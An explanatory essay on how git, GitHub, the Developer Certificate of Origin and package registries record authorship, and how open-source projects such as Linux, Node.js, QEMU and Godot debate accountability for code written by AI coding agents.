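# Trust in open-source maintainers who delegate commits to AI agents

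## How projects record who wrote, approved and published code

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, use and change. Each project has a few maintainers, who have the right to merge changes into its code or publish its releases. Most maintainers will never meet the people who run their software. An ordinary application can depend on hundreds of open-source packages, so the developer who installs them has to judge strangers by their records: the names and signatures on past changes, the credit lines, and the package's entry on a registry. A registry is a service from which users install released software, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python.

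Maintainers now hand part of this work to AI agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and commit changes to carry out a task. Two of them, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, run on a developer's own machine. An agent session is one run of an agent, together with the instructions, files and credentials it can use. A delegated change is one that an agent wrote on a maintainer's instruction and that enters the project on the maintainer's authority. Open-source developers disagree about who is responsible for delegated changes and whose name should be on them. Much of that disagreement depends on how the records work and who can write them.

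Suppose Ines maintains a small Python library that parses dates, and it wrongly rejects 29 February 2000. She corrects one line on her laptop, commits the change, opens a pull request, gets a review and merges. A server then builds the package, a registry publishes it, and a user installs it.

### The commit

Most projects keep their code in git, a program that stores a project's history as a chain of commits. Each commit holds the state of the files, a message and two identity fields. The author field is for the person who wrote the change, and the committer field is for the person who added it to the history. In Ines's commit, both hold her name and email address.

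Git doesn't verify the author or committer of a commit. It fills in both fields from two settings on the local machine, user.name and user.email, and according to Git's manual, other settings and environment variables can override each field separately. GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's open-source code, tells users in *Setting your commit email address* that they can use any email address. So Ines could put a stranger's name on her fix, and a stranger could commit code under her name that she has never seen.

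Git's developers intended to let people push commits under somebody else's address. When a user who was puzzled by this wrote to their mailing list in 2020, carlson (2020) explained the reason in *Setting the Email Address in ~/.gitconfig*. Contributors to git itself email their changes, and a maintainer applies each one and pushes it with the contributor's name still in the author field. A ban on other people's addresses would prevent this. When somebody pushes to a server, the server checks that their account may write to the repository, not that the account belongs to the author. For projects that worry about false names, carlson recommended requiring signed commits.

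A commit signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a certain key or account made the commit and that nobody has altered it since. To sign commits, a developer keeps a private key and uploads the matching public key to GitHub. This can be a GPG key, from a long-established signing program, or an SSH key, which developers already use to log in to servers. GitHub checks each signature and labels the commit "Verified" if the check succeeds, according to its *About commit signature verification*. It also checks signatures made with S/MIME certificates, which are used mostly in large organisations.

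The Verified badge has some properties that are easy to overlook:

- By default an unsigned commit gets no label at all. If Ines turns on a setting called vigilant mode, GitHub marks unsigned commits under her name "Unverified", which exposes a commit that someone else made with her address but without her key.
- GitHub tests a signature once and stores the result with a timestamp. The badge stays even if Ines later revokes the key.
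- GitHub signs commits that users make in its web editor with a key of its own. There the badge rests on Ines's login and not on any key in her possession.
- If a project merges with the "rebase and merge" option, GitHub writes modified copies of the commits and cannot sign them for her, so her signature does not carry over.

Sigstore, a free public signing service, lets people sign without long-lived keys. The signer proves control of an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a throwaway key to that account. GitHub does not list Sigstore signatures among those that earn the badge, but package registries rely heavily on Sigstore.

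### Trailers and the sign-off

Many projects expect trailers below the description of the change in a commit message. Trailers are lines of ordinary text, each with a label and a value, and whoever writes the commit message writes them too. The `git commit` command has options for setting the author, adding a trailer, adding a sign-off and signing with a key. Only signing with a key involves cryptography. A sign-off is just a line of text, though the two are easy to confuse.

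The Co-authored-by trailer credits a second person. GitHub's *Creating a commit with multiple authors or on behalf of an organization* advises users to ask the co-author which email address to use, but the co-author does not have to confirm anything. GitHub has stricter rules for on-behalf-of, a rarer trailer that attributes a commit to an organisation. The commit must be signed, its author must belong to the organisation, and the email addresses must be in a domain that the organisation has verified.

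Signed-off-by has the most weight behind it, because it stands for a legal statement. In the early 2000s the SCO Group, a software company, asserted in litigation that its code had entered the Linux kernel without permission. The kernel's maintainers responded with the Developer Certificate of Origin, or DCO, a short text that a contributor affirms by adding the line. In the version that the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* reproduces, Ines certifies one of three things:

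- she created the contribution, in whole or in part, and has the right to submit it under the project's licence;
- it builds on earlier work whose licence, to the best of her knowledge, allows her to submit it;
- somebody who had already certified it gave it to her, and she has not modified it.

The contributor also accepts that the record is public and that the project may keep it indefinitely. The Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) is a one-way assertion by the contributor, not a contract or a licence. Many projects run a bot that blocks a change if the "Signed-off-by" line is missing. Git writes this line automatically from the name in its settings when the user adds the "-s" option.

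Linux kernel developers use trailers, lines at the end of a commit message, to record who handled and checked a patch. The kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* requires everyone who passes a patch along to add a Signed-off-by line, so the order of these lines shows the patch's route to Linus Torvalds, who has the final say on what enters the kernel. The person named in a Reviewed-by line states that they carried out a technical review, are satisfied with the answers to their concerns, and believe the patch is worthwhile and free of known problems that would count against it. Tested-by records that the named person tried the patch. Acked-by is looser, and a maintainer sometimes adds it on a reviewer's behalf after an emailed "looks good to me". Git treats all these lines as plain text, so the system relies on kernel developers holding each other to the rules.

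### Pull request, review and merge

Ines pushes her commit to GitHub and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before anyone merges it. GitHub logs which account opened it, which accounts commented or approved, and which one merged it. These entries are harder to fake than an author field because each one requires a login. GitHub stores them in its own database, not in the git history, so someone with only a copy of the repository does not have them.

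Merge rights also belong to accounts. A repository's owner decides which accounts may write to it and can set rules for the main branch, such as requiring a verified signature on every commit or a second person's approval for each change. GitHub does not let Ines approve her own pull request, but without an approval rule she can merge it unapproved. A project with one maintainer may have nobody else to approve changes.

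Projects commonly keep the script that publishes their releases in the same repository as their code. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that, by default, anyone with unrestricted commit access to that repository can also change the script. It recommends requiring approval from named people before a release is published.

### Build and publication

Under the older publishing method, Ines would build the package on her laptop and upload it with a password or a long-lived token. The registry would record that her account had uploaded a file, but anyone who stole the token could produce the same record. Nothing tied the file to the source code. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) acknowledged that the repository links on most npm pages were unverified and did not point to a specific commit.

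Trusted publishing removes the stored secret. It lets a named build workflow publish with a short-lived token. A workflow is a script that a hosted service such as GitHub Actions runs when some event occurs, often the arrival of a new version tag in the repository. PyPI announced the method in PyPI's *Introducing 'Trusted Publishers'* (2023), and npm followed two years later with GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), GitHub being npm's owner. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* gives the sequence, which for Ines's library runs like this:

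1. Ahead of time, Ines registers a trusted publisher on PyPI: her repository, the workflow file release.yml and, if she wants one, a protected environment.
2. She pushes a version tag. GitHub starts the workflow on its own servers and gives it an identity token, a signed statement of which repository and which workflow this is. The token follows a standard called OpenID Connect, or OIDC.
3. The workflow sends the token to PyPI. PyPI checks GitHub's signature and compares the contents with the registered publishers. It also compares the permanent ID number of the repository's owner, so that a person who takes over an abandoned username gains nothing by it.
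4. If everything matches, PyPI returns an upload token that expires within 15 minutes.
5. The workflow uploads the package with that token.

No one has to do anything after the tag for a new version to be published. On npm, a project can change this with staged publishing, which holds the version in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026).

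Trusted publishing protects the credential, but according to PyPI's documentation it doesn't guarantee that the code is safe or that the people who wrote it can be trusted. The registration belongs to the project, not to the person who made it, so if Ines leaves and her colleagues remove her account, the publisher she registered keeps working until somebody deletes it.

The workflow can also use the same identity token to create a provenance attestation, a signed record of which source and build workflow produced a package. It generates a single-use key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate issuer. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate that binds the key to the workflow's identity. For npm, the certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to *Details on npm provenance*. The workflow uses the private key to sign a statement that includes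 a hash of the package, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It then records the signed statement in Rekor, Sigstore's public log, and deletes the keys. The registry checks the signature and the identity before it accepts the upload. Because Rekor is public and tamper-resistant, outsiders can detect a later attempt to swap the file or its attestation.

GitHub's 2023 announcement included a real build record, for version 1.2.0 of the npm package sigstore. It contains the package's hash, the repository, the exact commit, the workflow file, the event that started the build (a push to the main branch) and the run number. A user can trace the package back to its source from this record, but it has no field for a human author or reviewer. The designers left people out on purpose. *Build Provenance for All Package Registries* (2023), from the Open Source Security Foundation,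 focuses on identifying the build system, because that is what produces the package, and puts authenticating humans and their intentions out of scope.

Whether a release gets an attestation depends on how the project publishes it. According to PyPI, it creates attestations by default for projects that publish from GitHub Actions through trusted publishing with the standard upload tool. When the feature became generally available, Sigstore counted over 20,000 attestations, with just over 5% of the top 360 projects taking part. On npm, provenance attestations are automatic for public packages published through trusted publishing from public repositories on GitHub Actions or GitLab. npm's *Trusted publishers* lists private repositories and builds on CircleCI, another build service, as exceptions. Maintainers can also switch provenance off.

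### Installation

A user can install Ines's new version with one command, and checking the records is up to them. An npm package with provenance has a badge on its page, and a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, checks the attestations of everything installed. PyPI shows attestations on a page for each file and provides them to other software on request. Python's new format for lock files, which list exactly what a project installs, can also include attestations. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains that once a user knows where a file should come from, a tool can check that it did.

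PyPI's *Security model and considerations* for attestations suggests a similar use in comparing releases over time. Someone who has seen every release of the date library come from Ines's repository can automatically detect one that comes from elsewhere or has no attestation.

### The same fix, with an agent

Now suppose that Ines opens Claude Code in the project's folder, describes the bug, and tells the agent to fix it, commit the change and see it through to a release. The two versions of the fix leave these records:

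| Record | Ines does the work | An agent session on her laptop does it |
|---|---|---|
| Author and committer | Her name | Her name |
| Signature and Verified badge | Her key | Her key, if git signs by default and the key is unlocked |
| Co-authored-by | Absent | The agent or its model, unless a setting removes it |
| Signed-off-by | Her name | Her name, if the session adds the line |
| Pull request and merge | Her account | Her account, if the session uses her login |
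| Upload to the registry | The registered workflow | The registered workflow |
| Provenance attestation | Repository, workflow, commit | Repository, workflow, commit |

DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control* explains that Claude Code runs the git program already on the machine and respects the user's settings. When the agent commits code for Ines, git therefore writes her user.name and user.email into both the author and committer fields, just as it does when she commits code herself. Tietze (2025), in *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software*, objects to this default and urges developers to list the agent as the author of commits it wrote.

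If Ines has set git to sign every commit, it also signs the agent's commits with her key, and GitHub finds a valid signature from a key on her account. She would notice the signing only if the key required a passphrase or a physical touch each time.

Commits made with an agent can differ from others in one line, the Co-authored-by trailer. Claude Code by default adds one with the name of the model, and Codex adds one with its own name. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI used an instruction in the model's prompt rather than a hook, a script that git runs automatically at each commit, so the model writes the line itself. Codex users can change the text, or remove it by leaving the setting empty. Claude Code has an equivalent switch, and a guide to it on the site VelvetShark promises developers that their commits will be "100% yours again".

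Maintainers of the same project can have different settings for the line that credits an AI tool in a commit. According to Anthropic's reference for Claude Code, a personal settings file applies to every project on one person's machine but not to colleagues' machines. A project settings file reaches colleagues only if somebody commits it to the repository. Two maintainers who delegate the same kind of work to the same tool can therefore leave different commit histories, and a user cannot tell a commit whose credit line was removed from one written by hand.

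If the session adds "-s" to its commit command, git writes a Signed-off-by line with Ines's name, the DCO bot finds the line it checks for, and the history contains her legal certification whether or not she has read the change. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, in the edition for kernel 7.0, bars agents from adding the line because only humans can legally certify the DCO. The human submitter must review the generated code, check its licensing, add the sign-off personally and take full responsibility. That edition also called for an Assisted-by trailer with the agent's name and model version. In July 2026 Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, circulated a patch by the kernel developer Christian Brauner that would cut the entry to the word "LLM", because the longer form gave software companies free advertising. Corbet also mentioned that at least one maintainer was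 removing the tag from patches before applying them.

If Ines has logged in to GitHub from her command line, the session can use that login to open a pull request, and GitHub records her account as the one that opened it. If the branch has no approval rule, the session can also merge the pull request through her account. It can then push the version tag with her credentials, which starts the release workflow.

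From that point, the publishing process is the same in both cases. The workflow presents an identity token naming the same repository and workflow, PyPI matches it in the same way, and Sigstore certifies the same identity. An attestation covers the path from a commit to a package, which begins after the agent has finished its work.

Some agents run on a vendor's servers as a GitHub App, a software account with its own identity, and their commits can carry the App's name instead of a person's. GitHub marks such a commit Verified if the App itself made the request and included no custom author details. Ines might still merge the commit, and the release would go out through the same workflow under the same attestation.

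A user who inspects the new version of the date library may find Ines's name, her Verified badge, her sign-off and a valid attestation. All of them would be there whether she spent an afternoon on the fix or typed one sentence to an agent. Which of these records still justify the trust users place in them?

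## The view that whoever signs off answers for the agent's work

On one view, Ines's name, her sign-off and her login on the merge all still show who answers for the change, which is Ines. They never showed who typed the code. An agent is a tool, like a compiler, and open-source projects already have the norm they need: a named person takes full responsibility for whatever they submit, however they made it.

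### Why a named person might be enough

Open-source maintainers vouched for other people's code long before agents existed. Linux kernel maintainers sign off on patches they pass along from strangers, and when Ines merges a fix from someone she has never met, her users rely on her decision to accept it. If that decision is sound, it makes little difference to them whether the first draft came from a stranger, a forum answer or an agent.

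Responsibility also requires someone who can be held to account. If the new release of the date library corrupts a user's records, the user can ask Ines what happened, press her for a fix, and drop the library if she dismisses the problem. The user can't do this with the agent session, which ended when Ines closed the terminal. Listing the agent as the author would leave users with nobody to turn to and might give Ines an excuse to avoid responsibility.

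A rule that makes contributors answer for every change is also easier to apply than a ban, because nobody has to detect whether they used AI. Springer, in *Should AI implement core features in critical software?*, calls a ban on AI contributions unrealistic because AI is already part of ordinary development, maintainers can hardly check where code came from, and there is no clear line between AI and other tools.

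Ines knows which parts of her library are fragile, and if she will have to answer for a bad release, she has a reason to focus on them before she signs off. A checklist written by outsiders might make her treat a one-line leap-year fix and a rewritten parser alike.

Several organisations have written this view into policy. The *AI Usage Policy* of webpack, a tool that bundles JavaScript files, always treats the contributor as the author and holds them fully accountable. OpenInfra, a foundation for cloud infrastructure software, welcomes AI tools but wants an accountable human author who understands the work and signs off under the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The Academy Software Foundation, which hosts software for the film industry, expects authors to be able to explain what they submit and adds that there is "nothing new about this policy". The analyst firm RedMonk compared such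 policies and found that the DCO is becoming their main legal mechanism.

### The Linux kernel's rule

The kernel's maintainers reached a consensus on AI tools at their 2025 Maintainers Summit, and Sasha Levin cited that consensus in the patch *docs* when he proposed a written policy. His patch created a 59-line document on coding assistants and added a notice to the kernel's README file instructing any AI coding assistant to read the document before contributing. Jonathan Corbet, who looks after the kernel's documentation, replied that he would apply the patch if nobody objected. About two weeks later, he wrote that nobody had and applied it.

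Levin's text already banned agents from signing off and gave the human submitter four duties: to review the work, check licences, sign off personally and take full responsibility. The ban gives these duties a definite starting point. If agents could add the sign-off line, the kernel's history would fill with certifications that no person had made, and at no point would anyone have taken responsibility. The wording of the kernel's credit line for AI tools changed during 2026, but the ban and the four duties were unchanged in the Linux kernel documentation that September.

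By then the document also included a procedure for assistants that find and fix bugs. The assistant must try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, and stop if the bug is not real. Otherwise it writes a fix, builds and tests it, and commits it without a sign-off. It must state whatever it could not build or test, because maintainers lose too much time on unverified reports. It then leaves the result for the human reporter to review and, in the words of the Linux kernel documentation, "must never send anything itself".

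This last rule appears in the bug procedure rather than among the general duties, but it goes further than they do because it requires a person to act before a patch reaches anyone else. Kernel developers cannot technically enforce it against an assistant that can use its owner's email program, so, like the trailers, it depends on people following the custom.

### The virtual file system in Node.js

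Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser, and many web servers depend on it. In January 2026 Matteo Collina, a senior developer on the project's Technical Steering Committee, submitted a very large delegated change in the pull request *Virtual File System for Node.js* (mcollina, 2026). The change lets a program treat files held in memory as though they were on disk, which helps with testing and with packing an application into a single file.

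Collina built the feature with Claude Code over Christmas 2025, and it came to almost 19,000 lines across about 80 files. It has to intercept more than 164 points inside existing Node.js functions. He wrote that nobody had tackled the problem before because of its size, and that AI made it possible. By 23 March the added and deleted lines totaled about 21,700, including 9,234 of code and 11,202 of tests. He disclosed in the description that he had used Claude Code heavily and said he had reviewed all the changes himself.

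Fedor Indutny, another Node.js collaborator, started a petition against the use of AI. Collina replied with *The DCO Debate* (2026) in his newsletter, Adventures in Nodeland. His grandmother made pasta with a kitchen machine, he wrote, and no one would have said the pasta wasn't hers, because she chose the flour, the eggs, the thickness and the shape. In the same way, he had chosen the architecture, shaped the interface in response to reviewers, caught and fixed problems the AI introduced, and understood what every part did and why. He had signed the DCO, so a bug or a licensing problem would be his responsibility. Collina considers whoever makes the decisions, reviews the result and signs it to be the change's author.

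The pasta comparison is imperfect because an agent makes many small choices that the person in charge learns of only by reading its work closely. A pasta machine makes no decisions, and the cook can see everything it has done.

One such choice was how to number virtual files. An operating system gives each open file a number, and Collina's change numbered its virtual files from 10,000 upwards so that they would not collide with real ones. On 24 March a reviewer pointed out that Linux can issue numbers above 10,000. A second reviewer guessed that Claude had picked up the default limit on macOS, but Collina answered that it was the limit on his own Linux machine. Another developer described the method used in Yarn, a package manager, and Collina adopted it, which moved the virtual files to numbers above one billion. Collina answered the question and fixed the fault, as the view requires of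 a responsible author, but he had written on 18 March that he checked every line.

### What the Node.js committee decided

While the pull request was under review, Rafael Gonzaga, a member of the steering committee, proposed a draft of Node.js' *AI use policy and guidelines* on 4 March (RafaelGSS, 2026, *doc*). The draft lets contributors use any tools they like but expects contributions to come from people. The contributor "remains the sole author and bears full responsibility for every line", and disclosing the use of AI does not reduce that responsibility. Contributors who are asked why a change is an improvement may not answer that the AI did it. Collaborators may close a pull request without further review if its author has not personally understood, tested and verified the code, and may block people who keep submitting such work. Automated tools may not open pull requests unless the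 project has approved them in advance.

Indutny opposed the draft in March. Collina said he would ask the committee for an official vote and suggested holding it on 1 April. In May, InfoQ (2026) reported that the committee was still expected to vote and that the result would decide the outcome of the pull request.

The minutes of the committee's 6 May meeting (Node.js, 2026) record no vote, only a plan to ask Indutny whether he still objected. According to the Node.js minutes of the 27 May meeting, Gonzaga said the committee could consider the objections dismissed because there had been no communication for two weeks. Those minutes record no vote either. Two days later, Gonzaga formally dismissed Indutny's review, citing the project's rule on objectors who do not respond. The same day, Joyee Cheung, another collaborator, proposed removing many of the draft's references to AI so that it would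 state what people must do whatever tools they use. The guidelines were still an open pull request on 6 July.

On 6 May Collina split off a smaller pull request, mcollina (2026), which added the virtual file system without connecting it to the existing functions. He told the committee that day that he would wait for the AI policy "to land this", though the minutes don't make clear whether he meant the smaller change or the original. The project merged the smaller one on 23 May, as divybot (2026) noted while adding the same feature to Deno, another program for running JavaScript. The committee set Indutny's objection aside four days later.

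A second part, which connects the feature to the ordinary file functions, had followed by 29 May, according to the changelog *VFS lands, Buffer pooling grows* (2026). It reached users on 24 June in the release du Hamel announced in *Node.js 26.4.0 (Current)* (2026). Collina's original pull request was still open in early July, but by December most of what it proposed was in Node.js in some form. The Node.js documentation for version 26.14.0, *Virtual File System*, also covers loading program modules from virtual files. The feature remains experimental, and users must enable it with a flag.

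### Can anyone certify where a model's code came from?

Indutny's complaint was more about the right to submit the code, which the DCO certifies, than about its quality. As Collina reports the argument, a model such as Claude may have trained on code with no licence or an incompatible one, and research has shown that models can reproduce parts of their training data without the contributor being able to tell. Calling the model an assistive tool doesn't settle the question, because `cp -rf`, which copies whole folders, is also a tool, and nobody would argue that using it to copy GPL-licensed code into Node.js complies with the DCO. The submitter has the burden of proof. In his review of the guidelines, Indutny went further and argued that generated code cannot count as open source because it carries no explicit licence and no attribution to its original authors.

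The first of the three replies Collina relies on is his summary of a published analysis by Red Hat's chief technology officer, Chris Wright, and lawyer, Richard Fontana. They argue that nobody has ever interpreted the DCO to require every line to be the contributor's own creative expression, since developers routinely sign off on contributions that contain material too ordinary for copyright to cover. They add that commercial users worried for years about "laundered" code, meaning contributions that hide somebody else's copyrighted work, but that the problems they feared mostly did not occur.

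The second is from the OpenJS Foundation, the legal home of Node.js. Its executive director, Robin Ginn, wrote on the pull request that the foundation had consulted its lawyers and was content with the DCO for AI-assisted work. Nine days after Collina's article, its board adopted the OpenJS Foundation's *Policy on Use of AI Coding Assistants* (2026). Under this policy, anyone who submits code to one of the foundation's projects remains responsible for it, whatever part AI played and even if the project does not use the DCO. The policy therefore already covered Collina's change when Node.js merged the first part.

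Collina replies that the DCO has never been about how people write code. Compilers transform code in ways that developers do not follow, and people paste in answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow with little thought for licences. If wrongly licensed material gets in, the person who signed is responsible, just as if they had copied it by hand. He says the kernel community, Red Hat and the OpenJS Foundation reached the same answer independently, but they are less independent than he suggests, because the foundation's policy repeats the kernel's ban and its four duties almost word for word.

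All three replies are convincing about who should bear the blame, but they don't answer Indutny's point as well, which is about whether the contributor can truthfully make the statement. A developer who pastes code from a website knows it was copied and can look up the licence. But suppose the agent that fixed Ines's date parser had reproduced twenty lines from a GPL project. If she certified that she created the change and had the right to submit it, she would be wrong without knowing it. The DCO's option for code based on earlier work requires her to certify only to the best of her knowledge, but it assumes she knows there was an earlier work. Defenders of the sign-off can fairly answer that people also reproduce half-remembered code without noticing, and that projects have lived with this risk for two decades. How much agents increase the risk depends on how often they copy recognisable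 passages, and Collina's article gives no figure.

No court has tested either side's legal claims about the DCO. These include Red Hat's reading of what the certificate requires, the OpenJS Foundation's position that a person can certify code that a model wrote, and Indutny's claim that such code cannot be open source. Courts also haven't decided what consequences a signer would face if the code infringed somebody's copyright. The lawyers' opinions are good evidence of how careful organisations assess the risk, but they don't bind a judge.

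### Responsibility afterwards and care beforehand

Even if the courts agreed with Collina on every point, a user deciding whether to install Ines's new release would still not know whether anyone had checked that the parser works. Her sign-off only identifies the person to blame if it fails. Of the kernel's four duties, only the third, adding the sign-off line, is recorded in the commit history, and the line is the same whether or not she carried out the first, reviewing the code.

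Expecting to take the blame makes people careful in advance if somebody is likely to find the fault and trace it to them, and if they have something to lose. A fault in a date library may not surface for years, and by then Ines may have moved on. Open-source licences usually disclaim any warranty, so in practice "full responsibility" tends to mean a duty to fix the problem and some embarrassment.

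At the Node.js collaboration summit in London in April 2026, the security team reported a flood of AI-generated vulnerability reports, largely from people seeking bounties or public credit (Wu and Cheung, 2026, *Trip report*). Many had no steps to reproduce the problem or presented ordinary bugs as severe threats. The project paused its bounties and raised its requirements for reporters, but the volume still increased the time it took to resolve reports. Maintainers have more at stake than bounty hunters, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that putting a name on a submission creates little accountability unless that person has standing in the project.

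Delegation also makes it less certain that a maintainer who signs a change has checked it carefully. Collina himself argues that AI moves the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing it. A maintainer can approve an agent's function without thinking about each line, even though writing it by hand would have required that. If Ines used to write five changes a month and now signs forty in the same working hours, she is fully responsible for all forty but has less time for each.

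The virtual file system shows the gap even though its author was an expert and took care. As the original pull request approached merging, a developer opened an issue in the Node.js repository with a long list of findings. The developer rated one as critical because the new code intercepted file operations before Node.js had applied its permission model, which limits what a program may access. The list also included correctness bugs and gaps in the tests. A handwritten change of this size would have had faults too, so this doesn't prove that the agent made things worse. But the maintainer had written in good faith that he checked every line, and someone else still found a critical problem.

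Collina accepts that it is not enough for a contributor to say "I reviewed it". He proposes that projects ask whether the contributor understands the code, can explain the design, can respond to feedback without going back to the AI, and could maintain the code a year from now. Participants at the London summit suggested requiring short design documents and the maintainers' explicit agreement before anyone submits a large change, and a pledge of full responsibility. These measures produce evidence before the merge that the contributor understands the code, which a sign-off cannot provide.

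They also need a second person to ask the questions. A kernel patch passes through maintainers who add their own names to it, and Collina had many reviewers to tell him about file numbers. If Ines adopts the kernel's four duties for her date library, nobody else will check whether she carries out the first.

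## The view that a maintainer's reputation covers only their own work

Fedor Indutny objected to the virtual file system partly over who can truthfully sign the DCO. He also argued that people trust Node.js because its contributors wrote the core carefully by hand, and that this trust doesn't extend to code from a model, even when a respected maintainer submits it. If he is right, Ines's users have no particular reason to expect her agent's patch to be good, even if she accepts all the blame for it.

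### What users learn from a maintainer's past work

Suppose people have used Ines's date library for eight years. They have seen her catch odd calendar cases before a release and fix her few mistakes quickly. They trust the next version because of the earlier ones, which is reasonable as long as she keeps working the same way. If an agent writes the next parser, much of the basis for that trust disappears, because her users have no record of how well she checks an agent's work.

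Authors also came to understand their code by writing it. Someone who had written a date parser by hand could usually explain why it treated two-digit years as it did, and reviewers relied on this. Several teams working on the Rust programming language adopted a policy on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind coding agents, partly because they can no longer rely on it. The first problem Nelson (2026) lists in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* is that polished work no longer indicates effort and understanding.

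Reviewers adjust their effort to the contributor as well as to the code. Many projects are wary of a very large change from a newcomer but will consider one from a core contributor, whose status suggests that they worked hard on the code and won't waste reviewers' time. In March 2026 a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, argued that what matters is whether the review process is rigorous enough. Indutny replied that there is also a "reputational component" to how people review changes, "whether we like it or not". He wrote that a careless pull request is less likely from someone with a longer tenure and a deeper understanding of the code.

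This is a fair description of how projects work, and it explains why a delegated change from a veteran might be riskier than the same change from a stranger: reviewers would trust it because of a record the veteran built by hand. But defenders of the virtual file system appealed to reputation too. In the same discussion, a reader argued that somebody probably had reviewed the code carefully, given the hundreds of technical comments on the pull request and the standing of the people involved. Indutny's remark doesn't settle whether a long record shows that a person supervises agents well or only that they write good code themselves.

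### The petition to the Node.js steering committee

In his petition of 20 March 2026, *No AI code in Node.js Core*, Indutny asked the steering committee to vote no on the question "Is AI-assisted development allowed?" and to refuse LLM-generated rewrites of Node.js's internals. The signers acknowledged that Collina was a well-known and long-standing contributor, but worried that accepting such changes would break the "reputational bedrock" of public contributions that had given Node.js its standing. They called the DCO dispute "only a small part of the issue" and listed three more concerns.

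The first complaint was that the large AI companies train their models on copyrighted work and on open-source code without crediting its authors. A legal opinion that Node.js may accept the models' output doesn't resolve it, since the complaint is about how the companies obtained the material.

The second was about newcomers. The signers cited evidence that LLMs hinder students' learning and warned that a lower bar for accepted code could leave fewer people who understand the core, which would threaten the project in the long run. Maintainers of Godot, an open-source game engine, have a similar worry as reviewers. They review newcomers' work partly in the hope that the newcomers will become maintainers. According to Godot (2026), this hope makes a tedious job rewarding, and it is much harder to justify using free time to give feedback to a machine.

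Their third concern was cost. LLM tools need a paid subscription, or expensive hardware to run a weaker model at home, and the signers wanted reviewers to be able to reproduce generated code without paying. Projects already have a similar requirement for other generated files. QEMU, a hardware emulator, normally accepts a generated file only with the source that people would edit to change it. The equivalent for an agent's patch would be the instructions and the model, but a reviewer who ran them again would probably get different code.

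Reviewers can't rerun a colleague's thinking either, but they can ask the author of a handwritten patch why a line is there. Collina answered such questions about his file numbers. The argument about cost is therefore strongest when the submitter can't explain the code and the reviewer can only question the same paid tool.

The burden on reviewers underlies all this. Indutny agreed on Hacker News that generated code reads well enough to pass a quick review, and he thought this made it very risky to accept code without understanding its full implications. Another commenter guessed that careful review takes two minutes a line, or about 90 seven-hour days for 19,000 lines. Others found this absurd, and one said he reviewed around 1,000 lines of his coworkers' code a day. At his pace, each reviewer would still need nearly four working weeks. The pull request had by then been open for about three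 months, and one participant insisted that its reviewers were experts who had read all of it. So volunteers can review this much code once, for a feature they want, but it is harder to believe they could do it every month.

QEMU's volunteers have a similar problem with bug reports. In *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, Bennée (2026) described one account that filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes, and a report of nearly 4,000 words whose main point was that a program stops when given junk data. He also wrote that the reports had become more plausible over time, and that people get tired of reading them.

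### Projects that refuse generated code

Some projects have turned this view, or part of it, into a rule. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, was among the first. In *AI policy approved*, Górny (2024) announced that Gentoo's council had voted unanimously to forbid any content created with the help of AI language tools. The council banned it over copyright, ethical and quality concerns, according to heise online's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*, and may revisit the ban if someone makes a case for a tool that raises none of them. Arian Ott still cited the ban as a precedent in February 2026, when Debian's developers discussed their own rules in the thread *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026).

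NetBSD, an operating system, put its rule on LLM-generated code under the heading of "tainted code". The project already required developers to check the licence of any code they didn't write themselves and confirm with the author that it wasn't copied. *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024) announced that LLM output is also presumed to be tainted, and that nobody may commit it without written approval from the project's core team. Of these early rules, NetBSD's is the closest to the view in this section because it treats a developer's generated code as somebody else's work, although generated code has no author who can confirm that it wasn't copied.

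For legal reasons, the policy in QEMU's *Code provenance* is to decline any contribution if the project knows or suspects that AI generated part of it. Contributors may use AI for research, debugging or static analysis as long as they don't submit the output. The maintainers don't see how anyone could honestly certify that output under the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), and they are unwilling to take the risk.

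In May 2026 one of them, Paolo Bonzini, proposed a looser rule. He wrote that a blanket ban had been easy to maintain while LLM output was rarely usable, but had become harder to justify as the tools improved. His proposal (Bonzini 2026, *docs/devel*) would allow AI for mechanical changes, documentation, tests and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, all of which the project could easily undo if somebody's copyrighted code turned up in them. Core code would stay off limits unless a maintainer agreed beforehand.

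Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, questioned that exception. He argued that a maintainer can reasonably waive the ban if it exists to spare maintainers work, but that the whole project should enforce it if it exists to limit the damage from copied code. He also disliked letting LLMs write documentation, because comments ideally record what people intended the code to do, and that is lost when an LLM writes them from the code. The ban was still in QEMU's documentation in August 2026.

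Godot's maintainers give reasons that have more to do with trust. They announced in 2026 that people must write all code, with AI limited to small jobs such as code completion. They also automatically ban autonomous agents from the repository. They wrote that they can't trust heavy users of AI to understand their code well enough to fix it. They also decided that anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs permission before submitting a new feature, so that newcomers first build trust through bug fixes and documentation.

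Strudel, a program for making music by writing code, declines LLM-generated contributions mainly to protect its community. In *Humane post-AI policy for live coding software development*, McLean (2026) set out the principle that nobody should have to deal with generated code or text as part of their volunteer work. Contributors may use LLMs in private as long as none of the output reaches the project.

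Only a minority of projects with a policy on AI refuse AI-assisted contributions. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, examined 1,000 of the most popular repositories on GitHub and found 118 with rules on AI. Of these, 92 allowed AI-assisted contributions and 26 discouraged them. The 26 range from the social network Mastodon, whose maintainers "generally do not encourage" AI assistance, to the drawing program Aseprite, whose maintainers refuse it outright. The researchers found no policy in the other 882 repositories, so the study doesn't show what most maintainers think.

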